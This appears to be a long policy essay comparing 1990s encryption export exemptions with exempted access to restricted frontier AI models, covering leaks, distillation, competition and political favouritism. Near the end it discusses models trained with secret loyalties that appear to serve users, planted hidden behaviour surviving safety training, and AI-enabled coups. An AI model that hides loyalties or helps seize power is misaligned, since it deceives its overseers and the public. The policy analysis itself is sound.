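1. A bank applied for a special certificate from a certification authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. The authority issued these certificates only to institutions that qualified for the exemption.
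2. A customer in, say, Brazil opened the bank's site. The export browser offered only its weak ciphers.
3. The site sent its certificate. The browser looked for a marker showing that the bank was exempt, and checked that one of the few authorities allowed to issue such certificates had signed it.
4. If the certificate passed, the browser began the negotiation again and this time offered 128-bit ciphers.
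5. The bank's server chose a strong cipher. When the customer moved on to an ordinary site, the browser went back to weak encryption.

In 1999, the authorities began issuing the certificates to insurers, health organizations and online merchants. The design let a bank protect millions of customers without anyone checking the customers' identities.

However, every export browser had to contain the strong encryption, even though it used it only with sites that had the right certificate. Fortify, a free program written outside the United States, modified Netscape's export browser to use strong encryption with any site. The certificate check therefore stopped only people who didn't know about Fortify or didn't bother to install it, and that group probably didn't include foreign spies.

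The exemption also continued after the restriction ended. From January 2000, Microsoft and Netscape could ship browsers with strong encryption everywhere, but some certificate authorities kept selling the special certificates for years, often at a premium because few companies could issue them. The certificates helped people keep using outdated browsers that had other security flaws.

### The NSA's share of a Lotus Notes key

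Lotus, which made the office email program Notes, reached a different arrangement with the NSA and announced it in January 1996. Customers abroad got 64-bit keys, but the program encrypted 24 bits of each message's key so that only the NSA could read them, and attached the result to the message. The NSA then had to search for only the remaining 40 bits, which would take at most about 18 minutes at a billion keys per second. Anyone else would have to search for all 64, which could take up to 585 years at the same speed.

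This was better for customers than a plain 40-bit product, which would have been equally weak against everyone. But anyone who stole the NSA's private key would have gained the NSA's advantage over every foreign customer. Some customers also didn't know that the NSA held part of their key. In 1997 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that Swedish members of parliament and tax officials were using the export version, which surprised many of them. Lotus had not hidden the design, but buyers had to read about it to find out.

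### The public breaks 40-bit and 56-bit keys

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke the 40-bit encryption of a test order sent to Netscape's online shop. Using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers, he found the key in eight days, after trying just over half of the possible keys. He pointed out that many people could get that much computing power. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer. It tried about 830,000 keys per second, so a full search would have taken 15 days.

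The 56-bit limit did not last much longer. Volunteers who pooled their computers over the internet found a 56-bit key in June 1997. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found one in 56 hours with Deep Crack, a machine it built for about $250,000. Two months later the White House announced that companies could sell 56-bit products almost anywhere without promising key recovery.

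Officials thus gave general permission to export 56-bit encryption at about the time that a well-funded amateur could break it. The NSA lost little, since it could presumably break such keys too. The change was less useful to foreign customers, because the encryption they could now buy had just been publicly broken.

Foreign competition took longer to have an effect. By March 1996 Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide. A National Research Council committee read the brochures for some of the foreign ones and found serious flaws. For example, an Israeli product let users choose a key with no characters and had a "super-password" supplied by the vendor. The committee had no reason to think comparable American products were more secure. But American companies dominated the market for operating systems, browsers and office programs,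 and few foreign companies offered such software with encryption built in.

In 2000, the European Union abolished its controls on encryption exports between its members, and the Clinton administration then followed for those countries and several others, according to *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019). The aim was to keep American companies from being at a disadvantage, according to the notice published in the Federal Register (2000) on 19 October. The notice ended the special treatment of government buyers in the EU, Australia, Japan, Switzerland and five other countries. Government buyers elsewhere were still treated differently, and the United States still controls some encryption exports.

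### FREAK and Logjam

After 2000, companies no longer had to build weak encryption into their products, but nobody made website operators turn it off. Many servers kept supporting export-grade ciphers, often because the default software included them.

On 3 March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, short for Factoring RSA Export Keys. RSA is a method that two computers can use to agree on a secret key. Its own keys must be much longer than 128 bits, because an attacker can try to factor a large number instead of trying every key. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) describes how the attacker sits between a browser and a website, for instance by controlling a wireless network, and changes the browser's opening message to request export-grade RSA. A server that still supports export-grade RSA replies with a 512-bit key. The browser should reject a key it never asked for,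 but Internet Explorer, Safari and some versions of Chrome accepted it. The attacker factors the number and can then read or change the traffic between the browser and the website.

Researchers at the University of Michigan scanned the internet and found that 26.3% of all servers offering encrypted web pages were vulnerable when FREAK became public. Among servers with certificates that browsers trust, the share was 36.7%.

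Two months later, another team announced Logjam. *The problem of popular primes* (Bokslag, 2016) describes how this attack also tricks a browser and server into using export-grade encryption. Logjam targets Diffie-Hellman, another way to agree on a key, and exploits a weakness in TLS itself, the protocol that protects web traffic. Most vulnerable servers relied on the same few 512-bit prime numbers. After a week of preparatory calculation for one prime, the researchers could break each connection that used it in about a minute. They found that 8.4% of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable.

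Both flaws affected the March 2015 election in the Australian state of New South Wales, where people could vote online. The voting page loaded a script from an outside company's server that still accepted export-grade keys. *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) describes how the security researchers Halderman and Teague tested a FREAK attack, but only on the practice version of the site, which used the same setup as the real one. They calculated the key within hours on computers rented from Amazon, which let them insert their own code into a voter's session and read or change the vote.

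An attacker had to control part of the victim's connection to exploit either flaw, so the scan figures overstate how many people were in immediate danger. But they do show that a weakness meant for foreigners had spread far beyond them. The 512-bit keys come directly from the terms on which officials exempted mass-market software in 1992. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of encryption on the web, still lists export-grade RSA and Diffie-Hellman among its warning signs.

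### Bernstein and licensing without standards

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, which filled fewer than four printed pages. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for the program, his instructions in English and his academic paper. It withdrew its claim over the paper only after he sued.

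The rules also let anyone export a printed book of encryption code, but required a licence to export the same code on a disk. The government reserved the right to control printed code too if a computer could easily scan it.

A federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled two to one for Bernstein in May 1999. Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, wrote for the majority that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations, so the First Amendment protects it. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, meaning the government had to approve the speech before anyone could publish it.

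The US Supreme Court allows such a scheme only if any delay is short and fixed in advance, a court can review the decision quickly, and the government has to go to court and prove its case. The encryption rules met none of these conditions. Officials had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. An internal appeal could last for any "reasonable time", and a rejected applicant could not go to court. The majority concluded that the rules gave officials "boundless discretion".

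This kind of licensing also discourages criticism. The majority cited the National Research Council's finding that companies kept quiet about the process because they depended on the officials who ran it.

Judge T.G. Nelson argued in dissent that source code is mainly a tool for making a computer do something, and that most people who export it want to supply the tool, not discuss it. The government had let scholars print their code, which suggested that it was not trying to suppress ideas. In his view, Bernstein could ask a court to protect his own academic work but should not have been able to overturn the rules for everyone. This is a strong objection to the scope of the ruling, but it doesn't help justify the missing deadlines or the lack of review.

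The court withdrew the ruling later in 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Before they did, the January 2000 rules let people publish open source code on the internet as long as they told the bureau where it was. This gave Bernstein most of what he wanted, and a district judge dismissed the rest of his case in 2003. In April 2000 a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not strike down the controls. The government had changed its rules before the courts could reach a final decision, much as Commerce did in June 2026 when it lifted its order on Fable 5.

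*Bernstein* would be of limited help to an AI company today, even if the ruling had survived. The majority stressed that its decision was narrow and that much software is not expressive. People can't read a model's weights the way they read source code, and a company that only sells hosted access isn't publishing anything. The ruling's criticism of licensing without deadlines, criteria or review makes sense for any technology, but the Constitution requires those safeguards only when speech is at stake.

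### The officials' case

According to the National Research Council, senior intelligence officials recognised that encryption would gradually cut off their access to foreign messages, and they wanted to slow that loss. In a sworn statement that Fletcher quotes, a State Department official explained that encryption can hide the communications of foreign armies, and of terrorists and drug smugglers planning to attack Americans.

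The committee took this seriously, and 13 of its 16 members had clearance to see secret evidence. It concluded that the controls had had a "nontrivial impact" on the spread of encryption. American companies made over half of the world's sales of information technology, so when they left strong encryption out of their products, most foreign customers went without it. Major powers designed their own ciphers and were unaffected. The controls therefore worked best against governments and organisations that used ordinary commercial software. But the committee noted that few people used encryption even in the United States, where it was unrestricted, so it could not tell how much of the slow spread abroad was due to the controls.

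The controls also left many Americans with weaker encryption. Netscape sold a version of its browser with strong encryption in shops and offered a weaker export version online, and many more Americans used the weaker one because it was easier to get. Other companies removed encryption from their products entirely. Developing a second version was fairly cheap, but selling and supporting two versions was not, and about half of the industry's revenue came from abroad.

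The committee decided that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended relaxing the controls progressively but not eliminating them, and Gilmore (1996), in *NRC Cryptography Report*, sent its recommendations to a mailing list of cryptographers and activists. The recommendations were reasonable on the evidence of 1996, and the government eventually did something close to what they proposed. Neither the committee nor its critics could publicly weigh what the NSA had learned from weak encryption, because that remained secret. The members with clearances nevertheless thought the public could debate the policy properly without the classified details.

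The committee did not foresee FREAK. If it had, the case for 40-bit products would have looked much weaker, because they continued to do harm for fifteen years after their intelligence benefit had mostly ended.

### How far the comparison holds

Encryption mainly protects its user. A criminal can use it to hide messages, but not to break into a hospital's network. When the Commerce Department exempted banks, the worst likely result was that someone would use a bank's encryption to keep secrets. A dishonest employee at a bank with Mythos 5 could use the model to attack other companies. The case for restricting such a model, and for checking each exempted user, is therefore stronger than it was for encryption.

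Encryption was also much harder to contain than a leading AI model is. The National Research Council observed that a disk with encryption software looks like any other disk, that people abroad could make unlimited copies from a single one, and that a mathematician could carry the method across a border in their head. Nobody can memorise a leading AI model, and someone who has read a paper about such a model would still need enormous computing power to build another. Anthropic could also switch off Fable 5, whereas Microsoft and Netscape could not have switched off the browsers their customers had already installed.

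Open-weight models are much closer to encryption software. An exemption that gives some users early access to an open-weight model can work only until the model is published, and users can then remove a safeguard built into it, as they could remove the lock in Netscape's browser. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 resemble the export and domestic browsers in that they are the same model with different safeguards. But Fable's classifiers run on computers that Anthropic controls, so users cannot remove them with a program like Fortify, though they may be able to trick them, as Amazon's researchers did.

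Exemptions by purpose are also easier to enforce when the model is hosted. In 1998 the Commerce Department told online merchants to use strong encryption only for buying and selling, but it had almost no way to check whether they did. Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor what approved security teams ask their models to do, except where they have given up that ability, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

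Restrictions on hosted models should also do less lasting damage. Export-grade encryption outlasted the controls because it remained in millions of servers that nobody had checked, whereas a developer can remove an outdated safeguard from a hosted model in a day. Any lasting damage is more likely to be in other people's software, where flaws may stay unrepaired because the maintainers never had access to a model that could find them.

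The NSA has nearly the same conflict of interest now as it had in the 1990s. Back then it helped decide which encryption foreigners could buy, and it gained when that encryption was weak. It could also gain from the limits on cryptography research that it requested in 2026.

The largest difference may be how long a restriction can stay effective. American software had few serious rivals in the mid-1990s, and the controls slowed the spread of encryption for years. Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones, so a control on American models has much less time to work before foreign customers can get something similar elsewhere.

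## Whether exempted access spreads the capability

Each organisation that gets a restricted model under an exemption could lose it, misuse it or pass it on. How much this matters depends on what the organisation holds and on how soon an outsider could get the same ability some other way.

### How a restricted ability escapes

Thieves can steal a model's weights. Intruders can take over an approved user's account, and an insider at the developer, a partner or a contractor can let other people in. An approved customer can resell access to someone the developer would have refused. A rival developer can also use distillation, training its own model on the answers. Hosted access closes some of these routes and leaves others open:

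| Route | What the outsider gets | What hosting changes |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The whole model, for good | Partners have no copy to lose, but the developer and its cloud company do |
| Compromised account | Use of the model until someone notices | The developer can close the account |
| Insider | Use of the model, or the weights if the insider can reach them | A partner's staff can't take the weights, but some of the developer's staff might |
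| Resale | Use of the model by unvetted customers | The developer sees the requests but may not know who sent them |
| Training on outputs | A rival model with some of the ability | Little, because the answers have to reach the user |

The main benefit of hosting a model is that a partner's mistake is usually reversible. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a compressed copy of a Mistral model. Neither company could get its model back. Glasswing partners can't leak the weights this way because they don't receive them.

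Partners also hold lists of the flaws that the model has found for them. An attacker who gets a list of unrepaired flaws doesn't need the model. Hosting can't prevent this kind of leak because partners need the list to make repairs.

### The arithmetic of a longer list

Suppose each of *n* partners has the same chance *p* of leaking access over some period, and one partner's leak makes no other leak more likely. The chance that a given partner does not leak is 1 − *p*. The chance that none of them leaks is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The table gives this chance for lists about as long as Glasswing's at launch, Annex A, Glasswing in June, and Google's Fairwind Program:

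| Chance per partner | 12 partners | 100 partners | 200 partners | 650 partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 18% | 48% |
| 1% | 11% | 63% | 87% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 46% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Nobody knows which row is right. The restricted programmes are less than a year old, most partners' names are secret, and a company that has leaked access may not know it or admit it. The chance of a leak also differs between partners. A bank that gives the model to 75 employees has more people who could make a mistake than a software project with three maintainers, though the bank probably has better security.

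The assumption of independence is also wrong, because many partners probably use the same few cloud companies and login services. Shared suppliers make leaks rarer but larger than the formula implies. If each partner's entire 1% risk came from one login service used by all 100 partners, the chance of any leak would be 1% instead of 63%, but a failure would expose all 100 at once.

The formula also treats one leak as a complete failure, which is reasonable for weights because one stolen copy can supply everyone. By that measure, a developer with 200 partners adds little risk by including 50 more, since at 1% per partner the chance of a leak rises only from 87% to 92%. With hosted access, however, each leak does its own damage until the developer stops it, so the expected number of leaks, *n* × *p*, is a better measure. That number rises with each added partner, but a developer can offset the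 increase by finding leaks quickly.

### What has leaked so far

The best-documented leak of a restricted model began on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to Bloomberg's reporting, summarised by SiliconANGLE (2026), a small group from a private online forum got access through a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group had access, but how it used the model is less certain. Bloomberg's source said the group used Mythos regularly but not for cybersecurity work, and Fortune (2026) reported that it still had access about two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems.

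A shorter list of partners would not have prevented this leak, because it came through one of the developer's own suppliers. If *q* is the chance of a leak on the developer's side, the chance of at least one leak becomes 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. With *q* at 5%, the risk is 5% even with no partners. The group kept its access for two weeks, possibly because its requests were harmless and didn't trigger Anthropic's monitoring.

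Rival developers have copied outputs on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

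Anthropic based its attribution on network addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity. Outsiders can't check those records, and Anthropic uses the episode to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported. But the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) later made similar accusations in a joint advisory in September, which named six Chinese developers, including the three Anthropic had accused.

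The three agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. When Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July, Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total, because the Commerce Department's order had kept it offline for the second half of June. If the allegation is true, the data probably affected only the last stages of K3's training.

OpenAI found a similar campaign, which began in the first week of July and aimed to extract the reasoning its models produce before they answer. OpenAI says in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that the operators did not break its encryption or get into stored conversations. It linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence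 for this.

Moonshot responded to such suspicions by saying that K3's improvement came mainly from its own architecture. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, improved further after American developers had tightened their defences. This suggests that Moonshot does not depend entirely on copying, but copying may still have been important, because K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training and Moonshot could have reused answers it had collected earlier.

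Developers can make their models harder to copy. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, one kind of attempt to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also found that models trained on another model's exact reasoning did better on coding and defensive security than models trained on summaries of it. Hiding the reasoning therefore gives some protection, but a rival can still train on the final answers.

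Little of this copying has a known connection to exemptions. The models that US agencies say Moonshot copied were all available to the public, and Mythos is not among them. One warning sign is that in February Anthropic named security research programmes, along with educational and start-up accounts, as the routes fraudsters most often used to open accounts. It has since tightened its checks on such programmes. Some members of the Cyber Verification Program can use the models without Anthropic keeping a record, which would make copying by one of them much harder to detect.

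### How soon others catch up

A leak matters less if everyone will soon have the same ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long after a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on a general index each major open-weight model with that score became available to download. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, was 64 days behind. By 3 December the open-weight lag had grown to 93 days because no model better than K3.1 Pro had appeared.

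On 1 December, less than six months after Commerce forced Fable 5 offline, Amazon published the weights of a model called Ergo for anyone to download. Ergo matched Fable 5's score on the index and was 175 days behind it. It would fall under the federal framework's reported exemption for open-weight models. The index measures general ability, so Ergo may still be worse than Fable 5 at finding flaws.

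Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average for 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the private ones are probably the better guide. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release. A restricted model's lead could therefore be longer than any of these figures.

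K3.1 Pro has about three trillion weights, so few people own computers that can run it, but anyone without one can use the version Moonshot hosts. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's prices as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2 costs four times as much, and its users have to pass Anthropic's checks.

An exemption from a restriction on a leading model gives a head start of a few months, perhaps as many as ten. Encryption controls had an effect for years in the 1990s because most foreign customers used American software, even though foreign encryption products were available. The short lead limits the damage from a leak, since a thief gains only the months until an open-weight model can do the same work. If each partner has a 1% chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak among 100 partners is 63% over a year but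 only 22% over three months.

### What it costs to leave defenders out

The PHP emergency of October 2026 shows how much defenders have to do in those months. PHP, a programming language, runs about 70% of websites. An outside audit flagged one flaw in 2024, but the volunteers and staff who maintain PHP could not agree on a repair. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes their reasons: some repairs would have broken other people's software, few developers knew that part of the code well enough, and nobody knew how an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server.

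*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that in 2026 security researchers at Calif, with help from AI, built working exploits for PHP bugs that had been left unfixed because they seemed impossible to exploit. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, said that a review by AI companies in August first drew serious attention to the two critical flaws, later called PHP2Shell. The foundation released fixes on 21 October.

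The repairs came shortly after the first attacks. Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, and Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity began soon after the release. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the repair, and how to tell that it had worked.

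Whittaker concludes that defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacking. Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry overreacted. The low number of known break-ins can't show whether it did, because the warnings and shutdowns may have kept that number low.

Before the release, the PHP Foundation told a limited group about the flaws under an embargo, an agreement to keep them secret until a set date. *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) reports the foundation's complaint that Chainguard, a software security company, broke the agreement. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks justified shipping the repairs early. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) rejects those reports as unreliable. Amazon's record makes Lorenc's fear look more reasonable, but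 an early repair can also show attackers where to look, so a trusted member can endanger everyone else while trying to protect its own customers.

If a strong model had existed in 2024, early access to it would have helped the PHP team, because evidence of a working attack could have ended the team's debate. But the team would still have been short of developers, and even after the August review, the repairs took about two months. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the foundation called the long delay over the 2024 flaw a structural failure and asked companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security.

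Installing repairs slowly has also become more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned repairs for the Firefox browser into working exploits. Mozilla had published these repairs in Firefox's code but had not yet sent them to users. An attacker can therefore get much of the benefit of a defender's restricted model by using an unrestricted model to analyze the defender's repairs, and tighter restrictions on Mythos would not prevent this.

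### How long the list should be

The evidence doesn't establish the best number of partners, because nobody knows *p* or has measured how many repairs an additional partner makes. It does support treating weights and hosted access very differently. A developer should give weights to almost nobody outside the company, because a single leak is permanent. It can offer hosted access to hundreds of organisations if it monitors them and can remove them quickly. The known leak of Mythos came through a contractor, the known copying mostly involved public models, and a partner's leak would lose much of its importance within months.

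Who is on the list probably matters more than how long it is. Giving a model to PHP's core developers adds only a handful of people who could leak it and helps protect most of the world's websites. Giving it to one more large bank may add dozens and protect mainly that bank. Choosing recipients by how many people are protected for each person given access would be better than choosing them by an organisation's size or its relationship with the model's developer.

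Gatekeepers also need to grant access quickly. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications in two weeks, which is more than a fifth of a 64-day lead. A gatekeeper that starts with a few partners to learn how they use the model should expand the list within weeks. If it waits until it is sure that every applicant is safe, applicants may get the model at about the same time as their attackers get an equivalent.

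This case for a long list applies to hacking, where defenders can use a head start to repair software. It is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Scientists can use early access to work on vaccines and tests, but those take far longer to develop and distribute than a software update, so a three-month lead may achieve very little. A developer therefore has good reason to keep the list short for such a model, even though others will catch up.

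## Whether exemptions concentrate power

A short list of approved users limits leaks, but it also gives the people on it capabilities that their competitors, critics and fellow citizens lack. Companies on the list could gain an advantage over their rivals. Officials who write the list could use it to reward friends and punish critics. In the most extreme case, a few people with exclusive use of the strongest models could take over a state. Researchers have measured part of the effect on business. The evidence about favouritism comes from court cases and press reports, and concern about a coup is based mostly on reasoning about models that do not exist yet.

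### A head start over business rivals

Soon after Project Glasswing launched, Madhavi Singh made the antitrust case against it in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Google could use Mythos Preview to secure its browser, and CrowdStrike had the model too, but Google's competitors and smaller security firms had no access. Singh argued that once a similar model reached the public, the products of companies without access would be easier to attack, which would give customers who care about security another reason to buy from the largest companies.

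Singh thinks Glasswing may violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain competition. Excluding everyone else could count as a group boycott, and partners who exchange technical information in private could start to coordinate in other ways. The boycott theory looks weak on the known facts, because Anthropic chose the partners and American law generally lets a company choose its customers. The theory would be much stronger if a partner such as Cisco had helped decide to exclude a rival maker of network equipment, but nobody has reported that kind of involvement.

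The information sharing is harder to judge from outside. Singh suggests that Anthropic ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a planned collaboration. Such a review could limit how long the partners' exclusive access lasts and check that they use the model to fix flaws, not to improve their commercial products.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) measures the head start by counting the software vulnerabilities that companies disclosed each month. It compares 13 Glasswing members, the twelve at launch (including Anthropic itself) and IBM, with companies that did not have Mythos. It assumes that disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups without Glasswing, so it attributes any gap that opened after the launch to access. Compared with Chinese companies, the estimated increase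 was about 120% (*b* = 0.784 on a log scale, converted to a percentage change using e<sup>b</sup> − 1).

| Comparison | Period | Extra disclosures by Glasswing members |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese companies | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 120% |
| The 27 Chinese technology companies that Mosk identified by name | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 90% |
| 26 large companies outside China | October 2025 to May 2026 | About 40%, with weaker statistical support |
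| Chinese companies, pretending the launch came a year earlier | October 2024 to September 2025 | None |

The Chinese companies make the cleaner comparison because Anthropic's terms barred all of them throughout. The 26 companies outside China matter more for competition, since they include nine security vendors, five large banks and probably many of the members' closest rivals. The gap with these 26 is smaller, at 40%, but that is not necessarily reassuring because it covers only April and May. Later months are excluded because some of the 26 may have received Mythos in the June expansion. The lead over Chinese companies was also modest in its first two months, at about 27% and then 68%, and widened later.

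The 26 companies' disclosures rose by about a third after June relative to companies that were still barred, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. If the rise is real, exempting more companies reduces the advantage of those exempted first.

Members disclosed more flaws, but their customers had not clearly suffered fewer attacks by the autumn. Mosk found that members repaired reported flaws as quickly as before, and that the share of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds compared with Chinese companies. The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change, however, and disclosing more vulnerabilities lowers the share even if attackers exploit just as many. The benefit may come later, if attackers would eventually have found the flaws that members have now repaired.

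Some of the benefit also went to companies without access. Large software makers pay independent researchers for each valid flaw they report. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing members' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Mythos had made it harder to earn money from finding flaws in the members' products, so the researchers turned to competitors' products.

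Nobody seems to have measured whether exemptions affected prices, contracts or the number of new companies, and share prices are a poor substitute. *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* (Privette, 2026) reports that the 13 largest listed cybersecurity companies went from a sell-off in April to a gain of 64.4% for the year by 2 November. A rise across the whole group can't show that companies with Mythos took business from companies without it, because that would require comparing the two.

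*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) looked at how investors responded when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Futures linked to expected share prices fell by 1.8% for Anthropic and 5.0% for OpenAI. Alphabet and Meta fell much less than the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax. The paper suggests, without claiming to prove it, that large companies can offset a loss on models with their cloud computing, products and existing customers. If so, companies such as Google would dominate their markets even without early access to Mythos, and an exemption adds to an advantage they already have.

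### Companies that have read the rules

Knowing how the government reviews models can also be an advantage. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that only a handful of companies were present when officials explained the unpublished federal framework in August. Smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Even companies that work with open-weight models did not know whether they could submit one for review.

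Others think the exclusion of open-weight models could help companies trying to catch up, since they face fewer obstacles. Both effects are plausible. The result depends on whether buyers such as banks and hospitals start to insist on reviewed models, and there is no evidence yet that they have.

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, as Stan reported. The advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the coalition. The harm to small developers is probably limited so far, because the framework reportedly covers only closed models at the state of the art, and a company well behind has nothing to submit. But a start-up that hopes to reach that level has to raise money and plan a launch without knowing what the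 review requires, while its largest competitors know.

### Rewards and punishments from the White House

The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which officials clear only one party's national committee to use a new model. That party could benefit without misusing it. With a model like Mythos, it could find and fix security flaws in its own systems, while the other party stayed as exposed as before to attacks like the one in 2016, when Russian hackers stole and released Democratic emails during the presidential campaign.

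The Center also imagines a president who holds back one company's model but lets a competitor his family has invested in release its own, or who secretly demands politically acceptable answers as a condition of release. It doesn't claim that any of this has happened.

Officials can influence who gets access. They cleared trusted partners all summer, and Anthropic removed SK Telecom from Glasswing at the White House's request. There is also some evidence that officials are willing to punish companies. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in the dispute over military contracts, though the appeals court in Washington disagreed. That dispute concerned government purchasing, so it does not show that officials have abused the list of trusted partners.

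Secrecy also makes such abuse hard to detect, so Protect Democracy's request for the government's records matters. El-Mallawany says in a court statement that Anthropic's chief executive had asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Journalists and others outside the process need the names of the cleared partners to check whether companies that donated to the president's party got access more often than similar companies that did not.

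Officials can also show favour in ways that leave no record. In the August essay *Locked Down*, Leicht predicts that officials who see every strong model first will rarely need to forbid one, because they can drag out the tests or "call back on Monday instead of Friday". Leicht thinks developers will go along because they fear something worse, citing the export order against Fable 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the question of who may use these models as quietly moving out of open politics.

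Defenders of the current system can reply that security decisions always need discretion. A company can meet every item on a published checklist and still be under the influence of a foreign intelligence service, and officials may be unable to explain their doubts without exposing a source. Courts and elections also limit how officials can use that discretion. Lin struck down the broadest measures against Anthropic, and Protect Democracy's lawsuit forced the government to list the records it was withholding. Democrats swept the midterm elections in November, so the new Congress could hold the hearings that the Center for American Progress wants. The Center itself says a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model.

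Some secrecy is necessary, but the case for it is stronger for sources and methods than for who got access. Courts helped Anthropic because Hegseth had announced its punishment publicly. A company left off a secret list may not know it has anything to sue over. Elections may also come too late, because a leading model's advantage lasts months and a congressional term lasts two years. A favoured company or party could use its head start before voters could object.

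### How few people a seizure of power might need

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, and they can refuse. In August 1991, for example, members of an elite Soviet unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.
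2. AI systems that surpass the best human experts at planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design could do much of this work instead. Combined with robots and autonomous weapons, they could eventually replace soldiers too.
3. A head of government or a general could then openly replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader.
4. The head of an AI company could do something similar in secret, by training models to be loyal to that person while they appear to serve the army or agency that uses them.
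5. A few people could also keep the strongest models for themselves. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months might grow into a very large one, and those people could direct the equivalent of a huge skilled workforce that no one else has.

Exemptions matter most for the last of these routes. When a developer or a government restricts a model to a few users, it creates exclusive access on purpose, usually for good reasons. How worrying this is depends on how much of the argument describes the present:

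| Part of the argument | What has happened by December 2026 | What is still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces people who could refuse | The Pentagon has agreements with eight companies to put AI on classified networks | AI and robots that can do the work of most soldiers, police and officials |
| Models have secret loyalties | Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a deliberately planted hidden behaviour can survive safety training | Someone plants a loyalty in a model that an army relies on, and no tester finds it |
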